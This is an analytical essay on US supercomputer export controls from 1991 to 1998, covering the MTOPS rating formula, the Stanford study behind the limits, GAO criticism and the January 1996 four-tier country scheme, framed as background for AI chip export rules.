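# Country Tiers in US Supercomputer Export Controls of the 1990s, and What They Suggest for AI Chip Rules

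## Supercomputer export controls before 1996 and how performance was measured

The United States has restricted the sale of fast computers abroad since the 1940s. From 1991 to 2006 it based its limits on a single number, each machine's calculated peak speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In January 1996 it sorted every country into four tiers with different limits, which ordinary commercial machines repeatedly exceeded. Since 2022 the United States has applied similar performance limits to artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and in January 2025 it issued a rule, never enforced, that again grouped countries into tiers.

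An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. In the early 1990s the US Commerce Department issued two kinds. Under a general licence an exporter could ship without applying, provided that the goods, the destination and the buyer met published conditions; the later name for this is a licence exception. A validated licence was an individual permission. The exporter applied for it and had to obtain papers such as a statement from the buyer and, for some countries, a certificate from the importing government, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) lists by name. (The bureau is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, since renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS.)

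These rules covered computers as dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. A weather service, an oil company and a weapons laboratory may all want the same machine, so officials reviewing a sale have to ask who will use it and for what purpose.

### Why governments controlled fast computers

Some calculations are useful only if they finish in time. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense departments, gives the example of code-breaking. If the operator needs a key within 24 hours, a machine that takes longer has little or no operational value. Calculations for missile and submarine detection must finish within minutes, seconds or fractions of a second. Aircraft designers can wait longer, but if they get an answer overnight instead of in a week, they try more variants and end up with better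 aircraft.

In June 1991, the White House said its main worry about supercomputer exports was nuclear weapons and missiles. President George Bush added cryptology, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare in a message to Congress in March 1992. Johnston (1998) adds conventional weapons, noting in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that American engineers had used supercomputers to design stealth aircraft, infrared missile trackers and acoustic detectors for shallow water.

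McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, point out that the designers of the first atomic weapons worked with slide rules, and that many experts think commercially available computers are enough to design a nuclear weapon today. A supercomputer helps with developing later generations of weapons, which are smaller and more efficient, and with simulating explosions instead of carrying them out. But simulation depends on data and codes that come partly from actual tests, and the few countries that have carried out tests guard these closely. Senator John Glenn warned in 1989 that a country might acquire an arsenal without ever exploding a device. If McLoughlin and Fergusson are right about test data, a fast computer alone would not have helped a newcomer such as Iraq or Libya much in doing this. It would have helped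 Russia or China more, because they had run tests and could use it to improve their weapons with fewer explosions and in greater secrecy.

### CoCom and the agreement with Japan

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies controlled computer exports through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949 to keep Western goods and technology from adding to the Soviet bloc's military strength. CoCom kept a common list of controlled items and could block individual sales by member states. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed explicit approval, and Washington's willingness to give it varied with the political climate. The Ford administration let Control Data Corporation sell Cyber computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, but the Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled a number of high-end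 sales in response to Soviet human rights policies and the invasion of Afghanistan.

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged the policy effective "beyond reasonable expectations" for fast computers, with few known cases of covert acquisition. Johnston notes that early supercomputers were large and few, and that they depended on the maker's support long after delivery. A buyer could therefore hardly acquire one in secret and keep it running, which largely explains the policy's success.

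The backwardness of Soviet computing is weaker evidence of CoCom's impact, although McLoughlin and Fergusson treat the state of Soviet-bloc technology after the collapse as a sign of it. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a paper by American and Russian specialists, puts much of the blame on cumbersome political and economic structures and a poor manufacturing base. Soviet plants could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, at a time when Western chips held over a million. The embargo may have widened that gap by cutting Soviet designers off from Western components, but it is unlikely to have created it.

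Small computers were the first to be released from export controls. By the mid-1980s manufacturers around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT. Regulators then had to draw a line between ordinary computers and supercomputers. CoCom broke up in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded it in 1996, has no power to block a member's sale.

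CoCom had only ever controlled sales to communist countries, so when Japanese firms learned to build supercomputers in the early 1980s, they could sell them to the rest of the world on whatever terms they chose. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments therefore agreed to coordinate supercomputer sales to third countries, including non-communist ones. For seven years the accord covered the ten or so fastest machines, listed by name, and any new model that exceeded 100 Mflops (millions of floating-point operations per second; scientific programs mostly use floating-point arithmetic). The US government published no regulations. An interagency group under the Commerce Department informally settled the terms of each sale with the few manufacturers.

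Those terms usually included security safeguards, which were conditions on how the buyer ran the machine, such as round-the-clock surveillance, audit software that recorded what the computer did, or limits on who could use it. In 1986, India's weather bureau installed a Cray X-MP under safeguards that kept the country's scientists away from it. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart list such constraints and the high price of foreign machines among the reasons Indian institutes began to build their own parallel computers from commercial chips.

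American manufacturers also complained that they could not read the terms of an unpublished accord, that licensing decisions were arbitrary, and that the Japanese government held its own firms to looser standards.

### From named machines to 1,500 MTOPS

In the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, Congress required the government to publish a definition of a supercomputer. That December, the Commerce Department proposed to include any computer above 160 Mflops, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, a 1970s machine. Industry thought this limit was too low. In January 1990, the department instead proposed three limits, at 100, 150 and 300 Mflops, with safeguards that depended mainly on the country of destination.

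Neither proposal was final when the unit changed. In June 1990 CoCom adopted composite theoretical performance (CTP), a rating in MTOPS that also covers arithmetic on whole numbers and adjusts for the length of the numbers a machine handles. Between March and June 1991 the United States and Japan renegotiated their accord, dropped the list of names, and set the limit at 195 MTOPS. MTOPS and Mflops are roughly equivalent, so the new limit was not far above the Cray-1 figure of 1988.

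Above 195 MTOPS each government had 30 days to review the other's licence applications, and the safeguards varied by country. US rules of May 1992 had five levels:

- The United States and Japan, as supplier states, applied no controls to each other.
- Major allies such as Britain and France faced minimal requirements.
- South Korea, Sweden and a somewhat larger group had to provide a safeguards plan.
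- Other buyers needed, in addition, a certification from their own government.
- Applications for restricted countries such as Iran would generally fail.

The US therefore sorted countries by risk before it introduced the four tiers of January 1996. In 1992 there was a single performance limit and the conditions of sale depended on the country, whereas from 1996 the limit itself varied by country.

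The limit of 195 MTOPS soon became outdated. In the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), specialists had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. By 1993 workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers and designers use, were being classed as supercomputers. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics early that year, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company was now building workstations that exceeded it. In June an executive of Sun Microsystems, another workstation maker, complained of losing sales to Taiwanese and Korean firms outside CoCom.

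In September 1993 the Trade Promotion Coordinating Committee, a committee of government departments, proposed raising the limit to 2,000 MTOPS, about ten times the old figure. Accounts of what followed differ. Johnston writes as though 2,000 took effect, and McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a unilateral American move that Japan protested. In the fullest account, by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, the administration wanted 2,000 but needed Japan's consent, so the two governments settled on 1,500 in December 1993, and the Commerce Department wrote that figure into its regulations in February 1994. McLoughlin and Fergusson also give 1,500 as the American definition from 1994, so the 2,000 limit probably never took effect.

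The same package eased the rules for slower machines. The administration freed computers up to 194 MTOPS for all destinations except the former Eastern bloc, China and the so-called rogue states, and sought CoCom's agreement to free machines up to 500 MTOPS. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, officials recognised in 1993 that they would have to review the limits again within 18 to 24 months, and that review led to the rule of January 1996.

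### How to calculate a CTP rating

Exporters calculate CTP by putting execution times certified by the manufacturer into a formula, so nobody has to run a program. The Commerce Department published the formula in February 1992 and used it until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it. The full method appears in a technical note at the end of the 2001 edition of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Computers*, the international list of December 1998, has the same coefficients.

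The basic unit of the calculation is the computing element, typically an arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that does arithmetic. One chip may contain several. The calculation has three steps.

**Step 1: the rate R.** If t is the time for one operation in microseconds, then 1/t is the number of operations per second in millions. For an element that does floating-point arithmetic, R comes from whichever of addition and multiplication is faster:

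R = max(1/t_add, 1/t_multiply)

For arithmetic on whole numbers ("fixed-point" in the note), an addition earns only a third of the credit:

R = 1/(3 × t_add)

If the element cannot add, its multiplication rate counts instead, at full value. If it handles both kinds of arithmetic, the exporter calculates both rates and uses the one that gives the higher final result. Modern processors are pipelined, meaning they start a new operation in each clock cycle before earlier ones have finished. The exporter uses the pipelined rate if it is faster. If an element performs two identical operations in one cycle, the exporter halves t. If it performs two different operations in one cycle, such as an addition and a multiplication, they count as the work of two separate elements.

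**Step 2: the word-length factor L.** The word length WL is the number of bits in the numbers that the element works on. The element's theoretical performance, TP, is

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96

L is 1 at 64 bits, 2/3 at 32 bits and 1/2 at 16 bits. Going from 64 bits to 32 therefore lowers an element's rating by a third at a given rate, whereas it would halve the rating if L were proportional to word length. The exporter calculates TP for every word length the element supports and uses the highest value.

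**Step 3: adding the elements up.** The exporter ranks the elements from fastest to slowest. The fastest counts in full and each of the others counts at a discount:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The coupling coefficient C depends on whether the elements share memory.

| Element's place in the ranking | C if elements share memory | C if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 | 0.75 × k |
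| 33 to 64 | 0.75 | 0.60 × k |
| 65 to 256 | 0.75 | 0.45 × k |
| above 256 | 0.75 | 0.30 × k |

The factor k reflects the speed of the links between elements. It is the total data rate of an element's channels, in megabytes per second, divided by 20, and it cannot exceed 1. It is left out for elements 2 to 12 if they rate above 50 MTOPS each. If a machine has both shared and unshared memory, the exporter first adds up each group of elements that share memory, then combines the groups using the coefficients for unshared memory. Exporters may use a lower coefficient for small shared-memory machines of up to 194 MTOPS, an option evidently left over from the old limit of 195.

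Both texts leave computers out of the sum if they are connected by local or wide-area networks, shared input and output devices, or links provided by software. The ratings of computing elements have to be added together only if the elements share memory or work together through hardware specially designed for that purpose. Suppose a buyer in 1992 ordered 32 single-element workstations, each rated at 190 MTOPS. As the processors of a single parallel machine with fast links, they would rate 190 × (1 + 31 × 0.75), or about 4,600 MTOPS, more than twenty times the limit. On an office network, they would count as 32 separate computers, each below the limit.

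### A worked example

A hypothetical 100 MHz processor completes one 64-bit floating-point addition and one multiplication per cycle. If its integer unit is ignored, these count as two elements. Each operation takes 0.01 microseconds, so R is 100, and with L at 1, TP is also 100. The processor is rated at 100 + 0.75 × 100 = 175 MTOPS, just under the 1991 limit. A second such processor sharing the same memory adds two more elements at 75 each, which raises the machine's rating to 325 MTOPS, enough to classify it as a supercomputer.

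For a real machine, take a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. McLoughlin and Fergusson give reported ratings of 6,500 MTOPS for a single chip and 190,000 for the server. If each chip were one element, the server would come to

6,500 × (1 + 31 × 0.75) = 157,625 MTOPS

which is far too low. Adding 32 chips with no discount gives 208,000, which is too high. The likely explanation is that each chip contains several elements. The 6,500 for one chip then already includes a discount on every element but the fastest, and to multiply whole chips by 0.75 is to take that discount twice.

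Let *a* be the TP of the fastest element on a chip. In a one-chip machine that element counts in full. In the server only one such element does, and the other 31 drop to 0.75. Everything else on the chips carries the same discount as before. So

CTP = 32 × 6,500 − 31 × 0.25 × *a* = 208,000 − 7.75 × *a*

This equals 190,000 when *a* is about 2,320 MTOPS. The chip's other elements would then have to total roughly 5,570 before the discount, since 2,320 + 0.75 × 5,570 is about 6,500. The two ratings are therefore compatible under the shared-memory formula, but both are round numbers and are not enough to determine what the chip contains.

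A machine's rating depends heavily on whether its memory counts as shared. In many large servers a processor can reach all of the memory, but reaches the part on its own circuit board faster than the rest, a design called non-uniform memory access (NUMA). The technical note did not cover this design. An industry advisory committee decided that such machines should count as unshared, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2003 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2004) made that interpretation official. If each of the 32 chips holds four elements and the links are fast enough for k to equal 1, then chips 2 to 8 count at 0.75, chips 9 to 16 at 0.60 and chips 17 to 32 at 0.45, and the rating of the same hardware falls by more than a third, to about 118,600 MTOPS.

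### What the rating leaves out

Memory access hardly enters the calculation. The execution times in Step 1 are for operations between registers, the small storage slots inside the processor, wherever the processor supports such operations. CTP therefore describes how fast a machine could calculate if its data were always immediately available. Real programs spend much of their time fetching data. In shared-memory machines, as Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart observe, access to the memory is an inherent bottleneck, and it made larger configurations hard to build. Yet the formula applies the same coefficient, 0.75, to the sixtieth element as to the second, so it probably overstates the performance of large machines of this type.

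CTP treats interconnection almost as crudely. Because k stops rising at 20 megabytes per second, a parallel computer with links of that speed gets the same rating as one with the same processors and links fifty times faster. The 2001 edition of *Category 4* shows that officials knew faster links mattered, because it separately controls equipment that connects computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, about sixty times the rate at which k stops rising.

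The people who devised CTP left out software because they wanted a simple measure that applied to many kinds of hardware and did not depend on any program. But what a buyer could do with a machine of a given rating depended heavily on its programs. Goodman, Levin and colleagues describe the iPSC/860, a parallel computer that Intel introduced in 1990 and assembled largely from standard parts. A foreign laboratory could have obtained most of the components, but Intel had put hundreds of person-years into managing the machine's resources and moving data around it. Goodman, Levin and colleagues call the hardware "all but useless" without Intel's operating system and file system.

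Good software could also make up for a low rating. As algorithms improve each year, a given problem needs less computing, so a buyer can do more under a fixed MTOPS limit with the same hardware. Soviet programmers had long compensated for slow machines by putting great effort into models and algorithms, and the 1994 paper's Russian co-authors considered the results very successful for high-priority applications.

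## The studies that set the thresholds, 1995 to 1998

In early 1995 the Clinton administration was already reviewing the year-old limit of 1,500 MTOPS. An interagency group chaired by the National Security Council wanted a study in time for that year's supercomputer talks with Japan, and Goodman and colleagues wrote it in about three months. Their report, *Building on the Basics*, became the main justification for the limits of January 1996. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates the executive branch for Congress, later reviewed all four sources that officials named. GAO reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that *Building on the Basics* was the only one officials cited consistently.

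### Three premises and two bounds

Earlier limits had come out of bargaining between departments, manufacturers and Japan. Goodman and colleagues wanted a figure that other people could derive again from the same evidence, so they began with the conditions under which a control makes sense:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers. Without them, nobody can solve these problems, except in a badly degraded form.
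2. Some countries of concern to the United States have the scientific and military means to work on such problems.
3. The computers have features that allow governments to control them.

A control has a purpose only if such problems exist and rivals are able to work on them, and it has an effect only if governments can control the machines. The study argued that all three premises held during the Cold War. For 1995, it tested the premises about problems and machines, and left the one about rival countries mainly to policymakers and intelligence agencies.

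They derived a range for the limit from the premises. The lower bound is the performance of the fastest machine that a country of concern can get despite controls, either by buying a Western computer that nobody can track or by building its own. A limit below this level burdens exporters without keeping such machines from these countries. The upper bound is the performance required by the least demanding military application that needs more than the lower bound. A limit above this level allows the export of machines that can run that application.

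Both bounds change over time. The lower bound rises as ordinary computers get faster, and the computing power that any particular application needs tends to fall as algorithms improve. Once the lower bound passes what an application needs, hardware controls can no longer prevent anyone from running it.

### The lower bound

Goodman and colleagues listed six features that affect how well governments and manufacturers can keep track of a computer:

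- Size: a small machine needs no liquid cooling or special room, and is easy to move.
- Age: one manufacturer reported that customers removed half of its machines within four years, and makers often lose sight of a machine after its first owner sells it.
- Scalability: on some machines the owner can add processors without help from the maker.
- Number in use: companies' estimates of the point at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand.
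- Sales channels: if a maker sells through dealers, no single company follows a machine from factory to user.
- Entry price: below about half a million dollars, a machine fits the budgets of many universities and company departments.

Scalability, the ease with which owners could add processors to a machine, was decisive in 1995. In March 1994 Silicon Graphics charged $128,000 for a PowerChallenge with two processors and $1.2 million for one with the full eighteen. Owners could expand most machines of this kind by switching them off, inserting new processor boards and restarting them. They could expand the Cray CS6400 without switching it off. Cray and Silicon Graphics were confident that they knew where nearly all their machines were, but they could not know how many processors each one held.

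The authors treated these as the fastest uncontrollable machines of mid-1995, at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, once many copies are in use and a second-hand market has formed. The machines that would reach this age in 1997 were already coming onto the market, so the authors could use their ratings to project a lower bound of about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. They expected it to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade.

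The two-year lag was a judgment, and the authors conceded it might be too long. Often, 70 to 90 percent of a workstation model's lifetime sales came in its first two years. If a model became uncontrollable after only one year, limits between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would already be going out of date in 1996.

Computers built in Russia, China and India did not affect the lower bound. Designers there had once built some machines that were faster than any uncontrollable Western computer by combining many slow processors. India's Param 8600, for example, had 64 processors and a peak of 1,500 Mflops in 1992. But from 1992 nearly all American workstation makers adopted the same approach with much faster chips. Within three years the performance of their multiprocessor machines had grown about a hundredfold, and these became the computers that most undermined American controls.

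Networks of workstations did not affect the bound either, although Goodman and colleagues considered most of them uncontrollable. They thought these clusters performed well mainly on problems that split into nearly independent parts, so a cluster was not a fair measure of what a buyer could do with a single machine of the same total rating.

### The upper bound and the military applications

To find the upper bound, Goodman and colleagues reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications. Most of the data came from a database of the computers that project teams used or wanted. For a small number of projects, Goodman's team asked the engineers for the least computing power that would be enough, then looked up the MTOPS rating of the machine they named. Engineers seldom think about their work in terms of minimum computing power, and Goodman's team warned that the answers could be subjective.

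| Application | MTOPS | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the F-117A stealth aircraft | 0.8 to 189 | Estimated minimum; machine used |
| Global weather model, 120 km resolution | 200 | Sufficient |
| Designing the F-22 fighter | 958 | Machine used |
| Designing second-generation nuclear weapons | 1,500 or more | Minimum, and only with test data |
| Designing a candidate for a joint strike aircraft | 3,485 | Estimated minimum |
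| Tracking anti-ship missiles by infrared | 7,400 | Possible minimum |
| Modelling the sea floor for shallow-water acoustics | 8,000 to 9,600 | Minimum |
| Tactical weather model, 45 km resolution | Over 10,000 | Minimum |
| Modelling turbulence and noise around submarines | 21,125 | Only adequate machine |
| Processing signals from a multi-line towed sonar array | 120,000 or more | Estimated future need |

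More than two-thirds of the research and development applications could run on computers below the lower bound. Above it, one group of applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. Many of the demanding applications were in operational systems, such as sensors on ships and aircraft, rather than in weapons design.

The study set out several possible limits instead of recommending one. A limit of 4,200 to 5,000 MTOPS would control everything that was still controllable, but would soon be obsolete. A limit of up to 7,000 would release very few further applications and would last through 1996. With a limit between 7,000 and 10,000, the United States would give up control over machines for acoustic sensors, radar mapping and missile defence on ships. Above 10,000, it would also give up control over machines for military weather forecasts and simulations of nuclear blasts.

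On these figures, a limit made sense only within a narrow range and for a short time. In 1995 the range ran from about 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS, but the authors expected the lower bound to reach 7,600 in 1997. The government would then begin to lose control over the applications at 7,000, whatever limit it chose. The authors therefore wanted a review at least every twelve months.

The groups of applications are also less firm than they look. Each requirement is the rating of a machine on the market, so requirements cluster at the ratings of popular models. The study gives 21,125 MTOPS, the rating of a 16-processor Cray C90, for submarine design, acoustic sensors and bombs for deep bunkers. The 8-processor version, which the armed services used for weather forecasting, was rated at 10,625 MTOPS. Some of the clustering above 10,000 MTOPS may therefore reflect Cray's product range as much as the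 physics of the problems.

Even a close look at a single project could leave its minimum computing requirement unclear. Goodman and colleagues write that the F-22's designers could probably have used the 189-MTOPS mainframe from the F-117A project but chose a Cray because it was more economical. Shortly afterward, they write that less capable equipment could not have processed the high-resolution simulations at all.

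### Why the rating was a poor guide to use

One reason for such doubts is that a country's weapons designers can often use a slower computer if they are willing to wait longer for an answer. On a Cray 2, rated at 1,098 MTOPS, a simple model of a projectile striking armour took two hours, a fuller one took 40 hours, and a model of a strike on hybrid armour took up to 2,000 hours. Operational systems such as missile defences need results immediately, so their computing requirements are firmer limits than those for design work.

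A cluster's performance also depends on the kind of problem it is given. Goodman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers ran a weather model on up to 16 IBM workstations, each of roughly 40 MTOPS, joined by an ordinary office network. All 16 together had a nominal 640 MTOPS but took four times as long as a single Cray processor of 500 MTOPS. Neighbouring parts of the atmosphere affect one another, so the workstations had to exchange data constantly over a slow network. The researchers predicted that even with links a hundred times faster, the cluster would reach only half the Cray's performance.

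Code-breaking by trying every possible key is the opposite case. Each computer can test its share of the keys independently, so many cheap machines can replace an expensive one. The authors concluded that cryptology, one of the traditional reasons for controlling supercomputers, could no longer justify a limit.

Software could change what a computer was useful for without changing its rating. In late 1990, the US military's communications network in the Gulf, which ran largely on Sun workstations rated at about 21 and 53 MTOPS, could not meet operational needs. It was working efficiently by the ground attack of February 1991, and Goodman and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to software.

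A rating also leaves out physical constraints. A computer for an aircraft has to be small and light, draw little power and withstand vibration, so a machine the size of a refrigerator may be useless there, however fast it is. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended that the government keep a list of the applications it wanted to protect, and remove each one when uncontrollable computers could do the work at comparable cost. The government could then derive a limit in MTOPS from the list, though they doubted that the applications would form a neat pattern on that scale.

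### The GAO's objections

On 16 September 1998 the GAO published its report on the 1996 decision and a companion report, *Export Controls* (1998), which has the same main title and covers national security issues and foreign availability. That day a Senate subcommittee questioned the auditors and William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls. The hearing record is the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). The auditors also told the senators how the Stanford study team had answered their criticism.

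The GAO objected that Goodman and colleagues had called computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable without empirical evidence. According to the GAO, the researchers considered their information sufficient given the theoretical basis of their work, but they had no data on how many machines were installed at each performance level. They also admitted that they had not met their own definition of "uncontrollable".

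The GAO was right that the study documented its conclusion poorly. The conclusion rested on manufacturers' estimates and on reasoning about how companies sold the machines and how customers expanded them. When the GAO asked government agencies about violations, they had no evidence that any country of concern had illegally expanded an American computer. This is weak evidence that none had, because embassy staff made most of the inspections and usually lacked the expertise to notice extra processors.

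Reinsch answered that the 1998 market was the best empirical evidence. By his figures, manufacturers had sold thousands of computers of 1,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, a few thousand of 5,000 to 10,000, and hundreds above that. His staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel that offered many machines above 2,000 MTOPS.

These figures make the 1995 estimate of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS credible, at least as a description of 1998. They are weaker evidence for the forecast of about 7,500 by 1997, because they group together machines of 5,000 and 10,000 MTOPS and do not show how many were abroad. GAO reported that about 85 percent of the high-performance computers exported from January 1996 to September 1997 rated between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, so machines near 7,500 were a small part of the trade. But owners could add processors later, so ratings at shipment understate the performance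 these machines could reach. The forecast is plausible, but neither side's figures confirm it.

The Bureau of Export Administration nevertheless announced that the 1995 predictions had proved correct. It cited a forecast that computers of over 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997, which was far easier to meet than the study's own figure.

Goodman and colleagues called a computer controllable if government and industry could regulate its export and use at a tolerable cost. They acknowledged that "tolerable cost" is subjective, and they never estimated the cost. Senator Thad Cochran asked whether a computer could then be uncontrollable simply because nobody was willing to pay to control it, and Harold Johnson of the GAO agreed that one could read the definition that way. The GAO's objection on this point is fully justified.

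The rules themselves caused part of the difficulty in controlling scalable computers. Officials rated a computer in the configuration that the exporter shipped, so a buyer could import a small version and expand it. The Stanford team's follow-up study of April 1998 discussed rating each machine at the highest level it could attain, which would remove the worry about unnoticed upgrades. The GAO wanted the government to assess this option, as well as physically modifying exported machines so that their owners could not expand them. Either change would have cost exporters something, and a rating at full capacity would have put many more small machines above the limit. Without an estimate of such costs, nobody could say whether scalable computers were impossible to control or only impossible to control under the existing procedure.

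**What other countries could do.** The government had asked the Stanford team to assess how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes. According to the GAO, the team discussed only American uses. This is slightly unfair, since the study includes a general indication of selected countries' abilities in several fields, and the team concluded from it that some satisfied the second premise. But the study falls well short of the assessment the government had requested.

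The authors replied that the government did not collect the necessary data systematically, and Johnson conceded at the hearing that only the government could have supplied it. The larger failure was therefore the executive branch's. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had already studied how countries of concern could use such computers for nuclear weapons, but officials did not use this information in the decision. The Defense Department insisted that it had considered the risks, but the GAO found no threat assessment. The National Security Council refused to meet the auditors, so they could not rule out that one existed.

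Officials also could not document how they had chosen the 2,000 MTOPS limit adopted in 1996 for military buyers in countries such as Russia and China. They told the auditors that they had wanted to be conservative. The limit was well below the 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS described in the study as uncontrollable.

**Foreign supply.** In its companion report GAO applied the legal test of foreign availability, which asks whether a controlled country can obtain comparable goods from outside the United States, without restriction and in sufficient quantity. It found little such supply above 2,000 MTOPS:

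- Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad and had to obey American rules.
- Two of the three Japanese competitors reported no sales to the group of countries that included Russia and China, and the third gave figures only by region.
- One German company had made a few sales to that group, and the one British company had never sold a system outside the European Union.
- Officials put China's own machines at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, while an Energy Department official said that Russia had never built one faster than 2,000. China claimed 13,000 for its latest model, which American officials had not confirmed.

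The GAO was right on the legal test, because American exporters could not name any sale in these countries that they had lost to a foreign manufacturer.

Reinsch argued that this was the wrong test for computers, because a weapons programme needs perhaps five or ten machines, not an industry able to compete with IBM, and might buy American machines second-hand in a third country. The GAO's own findings give his argument some support. Officials in allied countries told the auditors that they did not enforce American re-export rules on computers shipped without a licence.

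The two sides were in effect describing different routes by which fast computers could reach Russia or China. Few came from foreign manufacturers, but American ones could arrive through countries where anyone could buy them freely. Reinsch acknowledged that the United States could close the second route only by restricting sales to everybody, including its closest allies. Machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were therefore uncontrollable as long as the United States sold them freely to allies. A stricter policy might have controlled them, but the administration thought it too costly.

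### Nuclear weapons and test data

In December 1997 a House committee ordered the Energy and Defense departments to assess the risks of exporting computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS, an assessment that was missing in 1995. The Energy Department finished its study of nuclear weapons in June 1998. According to GAO's summary, the value of a faster computer depends on how complex the weapon is and, even more, on whether the country has good data from relevant tests.

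- An emerging nuclear state could probably make only rudimentary weapons, for which personal computers are adequate.
- India and Pakistan might now make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because they had gained data from their underground tests of May 1998.
- China stood to gain most, particularly under a ban on all nuclear tests.
- Russia would gain less because it had so much testing experience, though fast computers could increase its confidence in its existing weapons.

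Simulations are of little use to a country without test data, and they add less for a country with plenty of data, which has already settled many questions by experiment. China may have been the most sensitive case because it lay between these extremes.

This agrees with what Goodman and colleagues found in 1995. They reported that a workstation of about 1,400 MTOPS could run "fairly robust" simulations of nuclear weapons, and that advanced designs required at least 1,500 MTOPS together with tests. They thought that even the fastest computers then available would probably not be enough without test data. The performance levels that mattered for India and Pakistan in 1998 were thus mostly below what they had already called uncontrollable. An export limit could still delay a purchase or make it more expensive, but by their figures it could not reliably prevent one.

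No comparable analysis existed for other weapons. The Defense Department had not finished its part by September 1998, partly because it had to wait until after July for the Commerce Department to supply information it had requested. Officials could not tell the auditors how particular countries would use fast computers to develop missiles or chemical, biological or conventional weapons.

### The 1998 follow-up

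Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) applied the three premises again in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They found that computers had become faster, smaller, cheaper and easier to expand, and that better connecting devices made it more practical to combine small machines. New and used machines were on sale worldwide, some by mail order.

They concluded that controls on hardware were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". There were many military applications, but few strongly satisfied all the premises. To do so, an application had to be extremely important, a country of concern had to be likely to pursue it effectively, and that country had to be set back severely if it lacked a computer that the United States could still control. A simple nuclear weapon did not meet the last condition because it could be built without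 such a computer, and code-breaking did not meet it because many small machines could do the work.

Advanced submarine design was a stronger case for controls in 1995, because modelling it required a large Cray. But a rival also needed special materials and precise machine tools to build the submarine, so it is uncertain how much denying it the computer alone would have held it back. To settle such cases, the government had to know which countries could put the computers to which uses. According to GAO, the Stanford team was still reporting in April 1998 that the executive branch provided little information on this.

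## The four country tiers of January 1996

President Clinton announced the new limits on 6 October 1995, a month before Stanford University published the study behind them. The Commerce Department put them into force on 22 January 1996 and published the text three days later. It used an exemption for military and foreign affairs matters to skip the usual advance notice, so companies could comment only after the rule took effect.

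The rule removed the word "supercomputer" and the single limit of 1,500 MTOPS from the export regulations. The Bureau of Export Administration assigned every country to one of four computer tiers. It also created a licence exception for computers, at first called General License G-CTP, with an upper limit that depended on the tier. The country counts below are GAO's.

| Tier | Countries | Exports without an individual licence | Licence applications |
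|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including most of Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia, Mexico and Turkey | Any computer | Not needed |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Brazil, Poland and South Africa | Up to 10,000 MTOPS | Generally approved |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Estonia | Up to 2,000 MTOPS for any buyer; up to 7,000 for civilian buyers and uses | Civilian: generally approved. Military or weapons-related: case by case |
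| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Below 6 MTOPS to Sudan and Syria; almost nothing to the others | Generally denied |

"Weapons-related" here means nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work. The government could still block a sale below 2,000 MTOPS if it learned that the machine was going to such a programme. Tier 4's limit of 6 MTOPS amounted to an embargo, since a personal computer with a 350 MHz Pentium II chip, a common model in 1998, rated about 408 MTOPS.

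For the fastest licensed machines (above 20,000 MTOPS in Tier 2 and 10,000 in Tier 3), officials could also demand safeguards from the rule's list of 36. An independent consultant might audit the buyer every quarter at the buyer's expense, or the seller's staff might have to approve each program before it ran. Enforcement was much weaker than the rule allowed. In 1998 Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, all of which they regarded as the exporter's job.

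### How officials placed the countries

Officials used six criteria:

- whether the country had weapons programmes or other activities that worried the United States
- whether it belonged to, or followed, the international agreements on non-proliferation and export control
- how well its own export controls worked, and how likely diversion was
- its overall relations with the United States
- whether the United Nations had imposed sanctions on it
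- its record in earlier licensing cases

The six criteria measure different things. A country might use a computer for its own weapons, or it might have no such plans but be unable to stop a dealer from reselling the machine. Because officials combined all six into one ranking, countries could end up in the same tier for unrelated reasons.

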